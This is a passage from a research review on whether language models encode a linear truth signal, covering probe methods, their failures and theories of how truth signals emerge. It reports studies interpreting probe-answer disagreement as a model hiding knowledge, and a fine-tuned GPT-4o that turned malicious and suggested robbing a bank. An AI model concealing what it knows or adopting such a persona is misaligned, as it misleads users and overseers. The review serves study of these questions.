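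The argument does not show that models lack a truth signal. Some of the listed properties, such as "true and contains no negation", include truth as a component, so a model that represented one of them would still separate true statements from false ones, but over a narrower range of statements. "Believed by most Westerners" is a more serious alternative to truth because a model could represent it without representing truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the inference that a system cannot track truth because it was trained to predict words, and they consider the question largely empirical.

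### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) seemed to avoid the labelling problem. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question add to 1 and are far apart. Burns and colleagues justified this by arguing that truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the condition perfectly. Suppose a researcher adds a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each question, using the same word in its "Yes" and "No" versions. Now take a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the word is "Shed", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 whenever it is "Banana". The CCS penalty for a "Shed" question is

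[1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0

and for a "Banana" question it is

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + [min(0, 1)]² = 0

Zero is the lowest possible penalty. A probe that tracked the truth and gave a probability of 0.9 to a true answer and 0.2 to the opposite answer would have a penalty of 0.05, so by this measure the probe for random words is better. A second theorem shows that, with a small correction to the formula, reversing any probe's answers to any chosen set of questions leaves the penalty unchanged.

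The proofs show that such probes exist mathematically, but they don't establish that a weighted sum of real activations can produce them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. CCS and two simpler label-free methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones well without the added words, but all three fell to 50 per cent accuracy with them. In a substantial share of its 50 runs, CCS sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

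CCS can also fail on ordinary sentences, without an artificial addition such as "Banana". Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain statements and their negations, using LLaMA 30b. The penalties were very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In one layer, the probe had learned to detect "not": its average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average to prevent this, but that step failed here.

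CCS can still find truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the texts, as it apparently did with the unmodified film reviews, where truth meant matching the review's sentiment. But the consistency condition does not guarantee that CCS will find truth. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agreed with a method that does not use this condition and takes the direction in which the activations vary most. This further weakens CCS's already modest result for GPT-J.

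### Different directions for different tasks

Training with labels keeps a probe from tracking random words, but the probe may still learn a pattern specific to one task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question-answering datasets. Three covered general factual recall, one biology, two mathematics and one reading comprehension. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. Probes trained on one recall dataset also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics worked poorly elsewhere.

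Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal). Most pairs scored below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. Two of the recall datasets scored above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions tended to carry over better, with a correlation of 0.59.

A cosine just below 0.5 corresponds to an angle of slightly more than 60 degrees, so "near-orthogonal" overstates how separate the directions are. The model has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Values of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore be evidence that the directions have something in common, though not necessarily truth. The probes' failure to carry over to new datasets is better evidence for separate signals than the angles are. Training on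 six datasets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted combination of the six directions.

A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven separate probes, but so did one made by adding up the seven sets of weights. If correct answers differ from wrong ones only in the first activation for one task and only in the second for another, the direction (1, 1) will separate both, although the two tasks share no signal. A probe that works on every task in its training data may therefore be combining separate signals for different tasks. Tests on unfamiliar tasks are more informative, and the probe that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on many datasets in 2024 did reasonably well on one such test.

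Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was correct, whereas most studies of truth directions label whether a given statement is true. A probe could predict correctness partly from how hard the question was, and what makes a biology question hard may have little to do with what makes a sum hard. The study is strong evidence against a universal detector of model errors, but weaker evidence against a general signal for the truth of statements.

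### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used given statements that took different numbers of steps to evaluate. The simplest were like "The city of Paris is in France." Others added "not" or joined two such facts with "and". Counting statements used the same kind of fact: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Here a model has to locate five cities, count the German ones and compare the total with the number stated. A separate set contained sums with one, two or three operations.

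In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single facts carried over well to negated and joined facts, but not to counting over longer lists. A probe trained on the easier task of counting over lists of two cities, which a model can handle by comparing two facts, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. The drop began with lists of three. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on new lists of the same length, so the activations contained information about whether the count was right. Arithmetic probes also carried over poorly, with those trained on sums with two operations scoring below 0.65 on sums with three.

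The topic mattered less than the number of steps. Probes trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined facts about cities. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary, so this result is some of the best evidence for a shared signal. But the two-city probe failed on longer lists of the same kind of city.

The prompt also affected how well probes carried over. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement, the average for probes trained on one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two-operation sums, which had carried over only weakly without the question, reached 0.96 with it. The question also changed the directions, and for simple facts the direction found with it was almost at right angles to the one found without it. A model may not need to evaluate a statement as fully to predict the next word of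 a passage as it does to answer a question about that statement.

The study's harder statements were also longer, and the researchers did not test whether the models could answer the counting questions themselves. They tested only four models, all chat models with nine billion parameters or fewer.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested such probes on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The tests covered 16 base and chat models and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Standard probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when an added procedure allowed them to abstain.

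The study's own probe classifies statements as true, false or neither, and uses the activations at every token, not just the last. Its scores below are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

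Probes trained on city statements, which earlier studies often used, carried over worst to other subjects. The average score on new subjects was 0.68 for base models and 0.77 for chat models. Most of the ability to carry over was therefore present after training on text prediction alone, although later training appears to have strengthened it.

The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, which they would be if a single line accounted for both. This fits the idea that a low truth score can mean either that the model has evidence against a statement or that it has no evidence either way. But the invented names are an imperfect test of that idea, because a probe might respond to "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string of letters rather than to a lack of evidence for the claim. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test, and the paper recommends trying more natural examples.

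"Neither" also differs from "unchecked", because it describes what the model has learned, not whether anybody tested the claim. A model may have strong evidence for a rumour that thousands of pages repeat, and none for a measurement recorded in a single laboratory notebook.

### Disagreements between probes and answers

Some early work interpreted disagreement between a probe and the model's answer as a sign that the model was concealing what it knew. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early base models. For example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer might give "yes" a high probability while the probe rated "no" as more likely.

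On most of the datasets, the probe and the model disagreed for more ordinary reasons. Often the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was close to undecided. The probe did better in these cases because its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. In other cases, the probe and the model each did better on different questions. A suitably weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. For GPT-J on science questions, the average scored 90.5 per cent, compared with 88.6 for the probe and 84.1 for the model's own answers.

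Liu and colleagues used "deception" only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and said they were not claiming that the model intended to deceive. Such cases were common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were 50.4 per cent correct, about chance, while the probe's were 71.0 per cent correct. The study used a single wording for each question, and Liu and colleagues thought a better wording would probably have changed the CREAK results.

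The comparison also favoured the probes because they had trained on labelled examples of each task. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on science and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on general yes-no questions. These models are very old, so the proportions may not hold for current ones. Researchers still need to rule out other possible causes before anyone treats a disagreement between a probe and a model's answers as concealment.

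### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four conditions that a pattern in the activations should meet to count as a belief. A pattern can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the verdicts a probe reads from the pattern should mostly be right on statements the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: the verdicts should fit together logically and survive rewording. A model that counts "Seven is larger than two" as true should not count "Two is smaller than seven" as false.
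- Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern should work across subjects. A line that points towards truth for cities and away from it for numbers would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring verdicts to be reasonable instead of accurate, since a model trained on misleading text could have good grounds for false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed.

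| Condition | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nearly perfect probes for simple, well-known facts | Weaker results for obscure facts and longer calculations | Met for simple facts |
| Coherence | Success with "not" and "and" in stronger models | Reversed verdicts on negations in early layers and older models | Partly met |
| Uniformity | Transfer between factual topics, and from simple sums to cities | Little transfer to counting or longer sums | Met within limits |
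| Use | Changed outputs when researchers push activations along a truth direction | Few tests outside simple statements | Partly met |

The evidence on whether models use the truth direction has improved since Marks and Tegmark's experiment, which prompted the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* instead cuts a sentence short, as in "The city of Riga is located in", and pushes the activations at the last token along the truth direction, first one way and then the other. It measures how much the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", differs between the two pushes, and subtracts the same difference for a random continuation of the same length. Suppose the pushes change the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and −0.3, a difference of 0.8, and that of the random continuation by +0.1 and −0.1, a difference of 0.2. The effect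 specific to the correct continuation is then 0.6.

Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, the strongest push along the truth direction had an average effect of 0.44 for the study's own probe and 0.16 for the difference-of-means probe, in units of the leftover variation in the measurements. This bears directly on Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms behind word prediction cannot be sensitive to truth, because the model is only continuing a sentence. The averages show that the truth direction affects correct words differently from random ones. But they leave out the sign of the effect, so they don't show that pushing towards "true" makes the correct word more likely.

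### One limited signal or many local ones

Truth probes may fail to carry over because models have no general truth signal, only separate patterns for different kinds of task. Or models may have a general signal that appears only when they know the relevant facts and can work out the answer while reading the statement.

The second explanation fits most of the results for given statements. Probes trained on simple sums also work on cities, which should not happen if every subject had its own signal. If the limit is instead what the model knows and can compute, probes should carry over better in more capable models, as Bao and colleagues found for negation. Adding steps should also make probes fail within a single subject, as happened with the lists of cities.

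The counting results do not fully fit the second explanation. If the model had worked out whether the count was right and recorded the result along the general truth direction, a probe trained on simple facts should have found it. The model may have stored the result somewhere else, which would mean it has at least two truth signals. Or it may never have finished the calculation, in which case the probe trained on lists of five completed part of it by combining partial results. Azizian and colleagues' biology results also fit the second explanation poorly, because many biology questions can be answered from memory, yet the biology probes did not carry over to general factual recall. However, that study measured whether the model's own answers were correct.

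On balance, the evidence favours a general truth signal for simple facts the model has learned, and more local patterns for statements that need further calculation. Repeating the counting experiment on larger base models would help to test this. If the probes fail because of the models' limited capability, those trained on simple facts should begin to work on lists of three cities, then four, then five, but if the signals are separate, they should still fail even when the model counts perfectly.

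## Why predicting text could make a model encode truth

Many base models contain a truth signal for simple facts, although next-word prediction does not reward truth directly. Training could still favour such a signal if it made the next word easier to predict, and researchers have proposed two ways it might. First, if people who are usually right also write alike, a model that recognises this kind of author can predict that the text will be accurate. Second, if errors tend to occur near other errors, recognising one helps a model predict the next.

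### Authors who are usually right

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) set out the first explanation, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They treat the training text as the work of many sources, such as the BBC and the conspiracy site InfoWars, each with its own beliefs and style. No source is right about everything, so a model cannot learn what is true by following a single one. But sources that are usually right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts. A model can then treat them as one type of author, or persona, and use the features of a new passage to infer which persona wrote it.

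This would explain how one truth signal could cover unrelated subjects. A medical handbook and an astronomy textbook share few facts, but a model that groups their authors together can predict that an article in the same style on a third subject will also be accurate. Joshi and colleagues define "truthful" as consistent with facts that most experts in the field agree on.

Their first experiments used Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations while it read each question, let it answer, and used an automatic judge to label the answer true or false. A linear probe given only the activations for the question predicted this label with an F1 score of about 65 per cent. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it identifies.) The score rose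 as Alpaca read more of the question. The probe did no better than guessing when given activations from the fixed instruction that came before each question.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model infers from the question what type of author would answer it. They add that the probe may be detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it, as in "Which star sign makes the best surgeons?" The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone cannot explain the result. The probe could also be detecting difficulty, because a model gets hard questions wrong whoever it is imitating.

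The second experiment tested whether training a model to answer truthfully on some topics makes it more truthful on others. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further on a small set of examples) using correct answers to 80 per cent of the questions, then tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. For instance, learning that blood type has no effect on personality does not help a model decide whether one day's weather reflects the climate. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The researchers themselves were the human judges, and the last column comes from a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions.

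| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on a quarter of the questions that produced the rise worked as well as training on all of them. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning moved Alpaca towards a persona it already had.

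Results on the separate set weaken that conclusion. Training on true answers raised the score there by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 11 on each figure. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to disagree. Training on false answers cut the score on the separate set by more than 23 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can switch to an unreliable persona than to a reliable one.

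### Two camps in an arithmetic world

Joshi and colleagues wrote a small artificial corpus of equations to test whether the personas have to be in the training data. Each line names an agent and gives that agent's answer to a calculation with an invented operator. Every operator has two possible rules, one of which the researchers call true. For example, 3 op 2 might equal 5 under one rule and 1 under the other.

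In one version of the corpus, agents A and B used the true rule at least 80 per cent of the time on every operator, and C and D used it at most 20 per cent. In the other version, each of the four agents was accurate on a different set of operators, so no group was accurate overall. The researchers trained a small language model on each version. They then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would follow the true rule, and tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher when the accurate agents formed a group. Without such a group, the results varied widely from run to run.

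In another experiment, an agent called G was accurate on three operators and did not appear in the training data for the fourth. When the training data included a group of accurate agents, the model predicted that G would use the true rule on the fourth operator too. Without that group, the model predicted that G would use the false rule, apparently because the agent most similar to G used it.

The model seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. For agent G, probes read the true answer from the model's activations every time and the false answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 46 and 24 per cent for answers to an unrelated operator. A truth signal in such a model might partly record which speaker the model is imitating. Researchers have since tested this possibility with role-play.

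Every line in the experiment names its author, which makes the model's task easier than it would be in ordinary text. A deeper limit is that the two groups mirror each other, so the researchers could have used the same training data if they had called the rules of C and D true. Predicting these equations led a model to sort the speakers into two groups, but nothing in the training data marked one group as accurate.

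### Persona features in later models

Later work has found components of a model's activations that correspond to types of speaker. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers broke its activations into simpler components and found one they named the "toxic persona". Adding this component to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

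Wrong answers in one field can therefore change how a model behaves in others, as the persona hypothesis predicts. But Wang and colleagues measured malice, which is different from getting facts wrong. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar components in four open models. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they instead searched a million web documents for those that activated the components most strongly. Many of these documents were about villains and domination.

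Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. These personas look more like villains than careless reporters. The two studies support the general claim that models represent types of speaker, but give little evidence that accurate authors are one of those types.

### What a model gains by tracking truth

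The second explanation does not depend on differences in style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that represents "the moon landing was a hoax" as false can give a higher probability to other false claims later on the same page, such as that the Earth is flat.

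To study this without differences in style or topic, they invented a language in which every passage has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "Oslo Norway Lima Peru". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a passage are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes. Both attributes therefore depend on one hidden truth bit, T, which is 1 if they are correct and 0 if they are random.

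Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct attributes and has read "Oslo Norway Lima". If it ignores the first pair, it can only rely on the overall rate, and gives "Peru" a probability of about ρ. If it notices that "Norway" is correct for Oslo, it can be almost certain that T is 1 and give "Peru" a probability close to 1. After "Oslo Egypt Lima", it can be certain that T is 0 and spread its probability evenly over all N attributes. The benefit is as follows, for large N:

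| Passage | Share of passages | Probability of the actual second attribute, ignoring T | Using T | Penalty saved, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | ρ | ρ | 1 | log₂(1/ρ) |
| Both random | 1 − ρ | (1 − ρ)/N | 1/N | log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) |

The penalty here is the same as in ordinary training, except that the logarithms have base 2, which gives an answer in bits. Weighting each saving by its share of the passages gives the average:

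H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty that T removes. When ρ is 0.5, knowing T saves 1 bit on each kind of passage, so the average is 1 bit, the maximum. When ρ is 0.99, it saves only about 0.0145 bits on a correct passage but 6.64 on a random one. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Most of the benefit comes from the rare random passages, where a model that ignored T would be confidently wrong.

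Training on next-word prediction can therefore reward a model for working out whether a statement is true, but the reward comes from predicting later words in the passage. By the time the model can tell that "Oslo Egypt" is false, it has already made its prediction for "Egypt", but knowing this improves its prediction of what follows "Lima".

### How a small model can detect a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very small model could compute the truth bit. Their model has a single layer, which averages information from the tokens read so far. The model then normalises the result, a standard step that rescales the activations to a fixed overall magnitude.

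After training, each subject adds one term to the activations that cancels the record of the subject itself and another that raises the score of its correct attribute. Each attribute adds a record of the subject it belongs to and a term that lowers its own score. In the table below, [Oslo] stands for the record of the subject Oslo and [→Norway] for a higher score for "Norway". All the weights are 1 for simplicity.

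| Passage | Added by the subject | Added by the attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo Norway | −[Oslo] + [→Norway] | +[Oslo] − [→Norway] | 0 |
| Oslo Peru | −[Oslo] + [→Norway] | +[Lima] − [→Peru] | −[Oslo] + [→Norway] + [Lima] − [→Peru] |

For a correct pair, the attribute the model recalls matches the one it reads, so all the components cancel, whereas four remain for an incorrect pair. If α₁ and β₁ are the subject's two weights, and α₂ and β₂ are the attribute's, the squared length of the total is greater for an incorrect pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is 4 here.

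The normalisation turns this difference in length into a direction. At the second token, the activations also contain a record of the token and a marker for its position, each of length 1. For a correct pair, the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. For an incorrect pair, averaging over two tokens halves the four remaining components, so they add 4 × ¼ = 1, and the squared length is 3. Dividing by the length leaves the position marker at 1/√2, or 0.71, for the correct pair and 1/√3, or 0.58, for the incorrect one. A linear probe can then separate true from false by checking whether the marker is above 0.64.

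Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each token contributes separately to the activations at that stage, so the activations for "Oslo Norway" and "Lima Peru" have the same sum as those for "Oslo Peru" and "Lima Norway". A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs therefore have the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so the true pairs can't both score above a threshold while the false pairs both score below it. A linear truth signal in this model is thus evidence that the model, rather than the probe, has compared the subject with the attribute.

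The same normalisation step makes the next prediction more or less confident. When the model reaches the second subject, it recalls that subject's correct attribute. The rest of the activations are shorter after a true pair, so normalisation amplifies the recalled attribute, but after a false pair normalisation shrinks the attribute and leftover components compete with it. For example, after "Oslo Peru Cairo", where the first pair is false, the circuit scores "Norway" as high as the correct answer, "Egypt".

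This is a counterexample to the strong form of Shanahan's claim about the mechanisms behind word prediction. In this artificial language, one of those mechanisms is sensitive to truth, at least if a true statement is one that agrees with what the model has memorised.

### Memorisation first, then truth

To see whether such a mechanism emerges without help, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model, this time letting training adjust every part of it. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ set at 0.99. The model learned in two phases.

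The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training passages. It then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in every passage, including the false ones, where this produced a large loss. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages, a linear truth signal appeared quite suddenly. At about the same time, the model began giving the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair. About one passage in a hundred was false, so the model had trained on roughly 10,000 false passages by then.

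The signal appeared later when false passages were rarer. It still appeared when ρ was 0.999, where it saves only about 0.011 bits, but this model did not develop it when there were no false passages. Some exposure to falsehoods therefore seems necessary, although the simplified one-layer model, which must give every earlier token equal attention, formed a truth signal from true passages alone.

Memorisation comes before the truth signal because a model cannot detect that "Oslo Peru" is wrong until it has memorised where Oslo is. A truth signal of this kind can therefore exist only for facts the model has memorised. This fits the probing results, in which the signal was clearest for common facts and much fainter for obscure ones.

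The researchers repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts on which Vicidomini also tested probes. They paired true statements with true ones and false with false, and trained small models on one type of fact at a time, such as where people work. The same two phases appeared in models with two, five and nine layers. The true and false sentences differed only in the attribute, so the signal did not depend on style. But because the researchers built the co-occurrence into the data, the experiment shows what happens if false statements cluster and is not evidence that they do.

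### Signs of the mechanism in larger models

If large models have learned that falsehoods occur together, a false sentence should lower the probability they give to the facts that follow. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about the languages that people speak. The model gave the correct language 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations from the "false" average towards the "true" average tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

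The hypothesis predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. Language models are good at continuing patterns of all kinds, and a list of people paired with the wrong languages is a pattern. The model may have picked it up from the prompt without learning anything about how errors are distributed in its training text.

Truth directions are also sensitive to context in ways that have little to do with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a probe's output for a sentence such as "The children are wet" changed when another sentence, such as "Four children are playing in some water", came before it. Relevant sentences usually changed the output, but sentences that should have made no difference often changed it too. The Llama experiment compared only true and false contexts, so it would be useful to test two sentences that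 are true but strange or irrelevant.

In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text, at different stages of its training. At each stage, they measured how often the model completed facts correctly, how accurately a probe could classify the preceding sentences as true or false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false sentences than after true ones.

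| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, since the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has slowed down. The resemblance is weak, because memorisation and the truth signal grow together for most of training, which they attribute to new facts appearing throughout training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The circuit from the one-layer model is therefore probably not what produces Pythia's truth signal.

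*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports newer results for OLMo-3, another open model with published intermediate versions. With a million labelled examples, a truth probe's error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training, and to 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 and then 0.072 at the same two points. Assistant training reduced the error further. The truth signal therefore becomes much clearer before assistant training begins, as both explanations require, but these figures don't distinguish between them.

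### Whether false statements really cluster

The co-occurrence hypothesis depends on false statements appearing together in text more often than chance would predict. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in MAVEN-Fact, a collection of documents in which annotators labelled each event. They kept 71,274 events labelled as certain and treated the two remaining labels as "certain-true" and "certain-false".

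About 2.1 per cent of the events were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false in 0.044 per cent of cases, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. This means that if one event in a document has the label, the chance that another has it rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 per cent. The share of certain-false events also varied 23 per cent more between documents than chance would produce.

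However, the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains that annotators judged each event "based solely on the provided text, without considering external knowledge". The label that became "certain-false" means that, according to the text, the event did not happen. In one of the paper's examples, a driver braked but was "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets this label because the driver did not stop, yet the sentence may be true. An invented report of a battle would likewise count as certain-true if it stated plainly that the battle took place.

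The statistic therefore shows that events which did not happen tend to appear in the same documents. This can happen for ordinary reasons. For example, an article about a failed attack will mention several things the attackers did not manage to do. One annotation rule may add to the effect, because annotators who labeled an event as not having happened were to give the same label to any event that was a precondition for it.

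The documents also come from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English-language articles about major events, a third of them military conflicts. Wikipedia's editors remove many false statements, so even correct labels would show little about rumours, propaganda or careless journalism.

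The evidence offered for the premise doesn't support it, but the premise is still plausible. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax probably contains other false claims, and a writer who misreads one table may well misread the next. A proper test would need documents with several claims each, and someone would have to check every claim against independent evidence. It would also have to control for topic, since some subjects contain more errors than others.

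### Frequency in place of truth

Even if falsehoods do cluster, the toy model's truth signal follows only how often an attribute goes with a subject in the training data, which is narrower than truth. Ravfogel and colleagues state that "truth" in their artificial language means the most frequent attribute for a subject. False attributes are random, so no particular error becomes common.

Real errors often become common, and the mechanism can then lead a model to distrust the better source even while working as designed. In the Mercury example, the wrong answer, "shorter", appears in seventy passages and the right one, "longer", in thirty. A model that worked like the one-layer circuit would memorise "shorter". If it then read an astronomy textbook that gives "longer", it would find a mismatch, treat the statement as false and become less confident in the textbook's next claim.

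A model could avoid this mistake by using more of the text. Suppose the thirty passages with "longer" also had the right figures for Venus and Mars, while the seventy with "shorter" contained mistakes about those planets. "Longer" would then appear alongside other accurate statements, and a model that grouped it with them could predict the surrounding text better. This co-occurrence might let a minority of careful sources outweigh a careless majority.

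Neither artificial world tests this possibility. In Ravfogel and colleagues' language, the true attribute is always the most common one. In Joshi and colleagues' two camps, the true and false rules are about equally common, so frequency cannot explain the result, but nothing else identifies the true rule either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* offers the rival explanation that models trained on contradictory answers favor answers that follow a consistent rule over errors that do not.

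### Well-written falsehoods and badly written truths

The two explanations overlap. Joshi and colleagues don't specify which features accurate authors share, so accuracy itself could be one of them. Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to make the persona idea measurable. The explanations make clearly different predictions only if a persona depends mainly on style.

A sentence's truth doesn't depend on how well it is written. "According to the most recent census, the Peruvian city of Oslo has 709,037 inhabitants" is false but well written, while "oslo is in norway lol every1 knows that" is true despite being badly written.

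| | Signal based on the author's style | Signal based on comparison with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written falsehood | True, because it reads like a reliable source | False, if the model remembers where Oslo is |
| Badly written truth | False, because it reads like an unreliable source | True, if the model can still recognise the fact |
| Well-written claim about an unfamiliar town | True | No verdict, unless nearby statements give a clue |

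The CounterFact experiment shows that a truth signal can develop when style gives no clue. The fine-tuning results of Wang and colleagues also count slightly against an explanation based on style alone. The researchers fine-tuned models on advice that was either obviously wrong or subtly wrong with more technical detail. If GPT-4o had relied on the advice's style, the subtle errors should have done less damage because they looked more like a careful author's work, but they did slightly more. This small difference may arise because models trained on the obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as malicious.

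*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well probes separate true statements from false ones when the statements are badly written. The researchers added typing errors or scattered punctuation, or changed the word order to resemble that of Yoda in *Star Wars*. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. They separated true from false less well as the altered text became more unusual for the model. Machine translation into French and Spanish also weakened the separation, although the translated text was not unusual for the model. The decline appeared even for questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form. It was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Google's Gemma-3 4B.

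This is weaker evidence for a signal based on style than it first appears, because Haller and colleagues altered the true and false statements in the same way and trained new probes on the altered versions. If bad writing had only made every statement look less reliable, true and false statements would have shifted together, and a new probe could still have separated them. The loss of separation suggests that the model had more trouble recognising the fact. A signal that depends on comparison with memory would fail for that reason.

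A direct test would put true and false statements in both careful and careless wording and train the probe on only one of the styles. For well-known facts, the evidence so far suggests that the model compares statements with stored facts rather than relying on style. This comparison is of little use for a new measurement or a fresh rumour, because the model has no stored fact to compare it with. It can then rely only on how the claim is written and on the statements around it.

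## What models learn from false and contradictory training text

A model that judges statements by comparing them with its memory can be only as accurate as that memory, and ordinary text often gives several answers to the same question. To study the effect of such text, researchers have written contradictory or false training text and checked which claims the model learned.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

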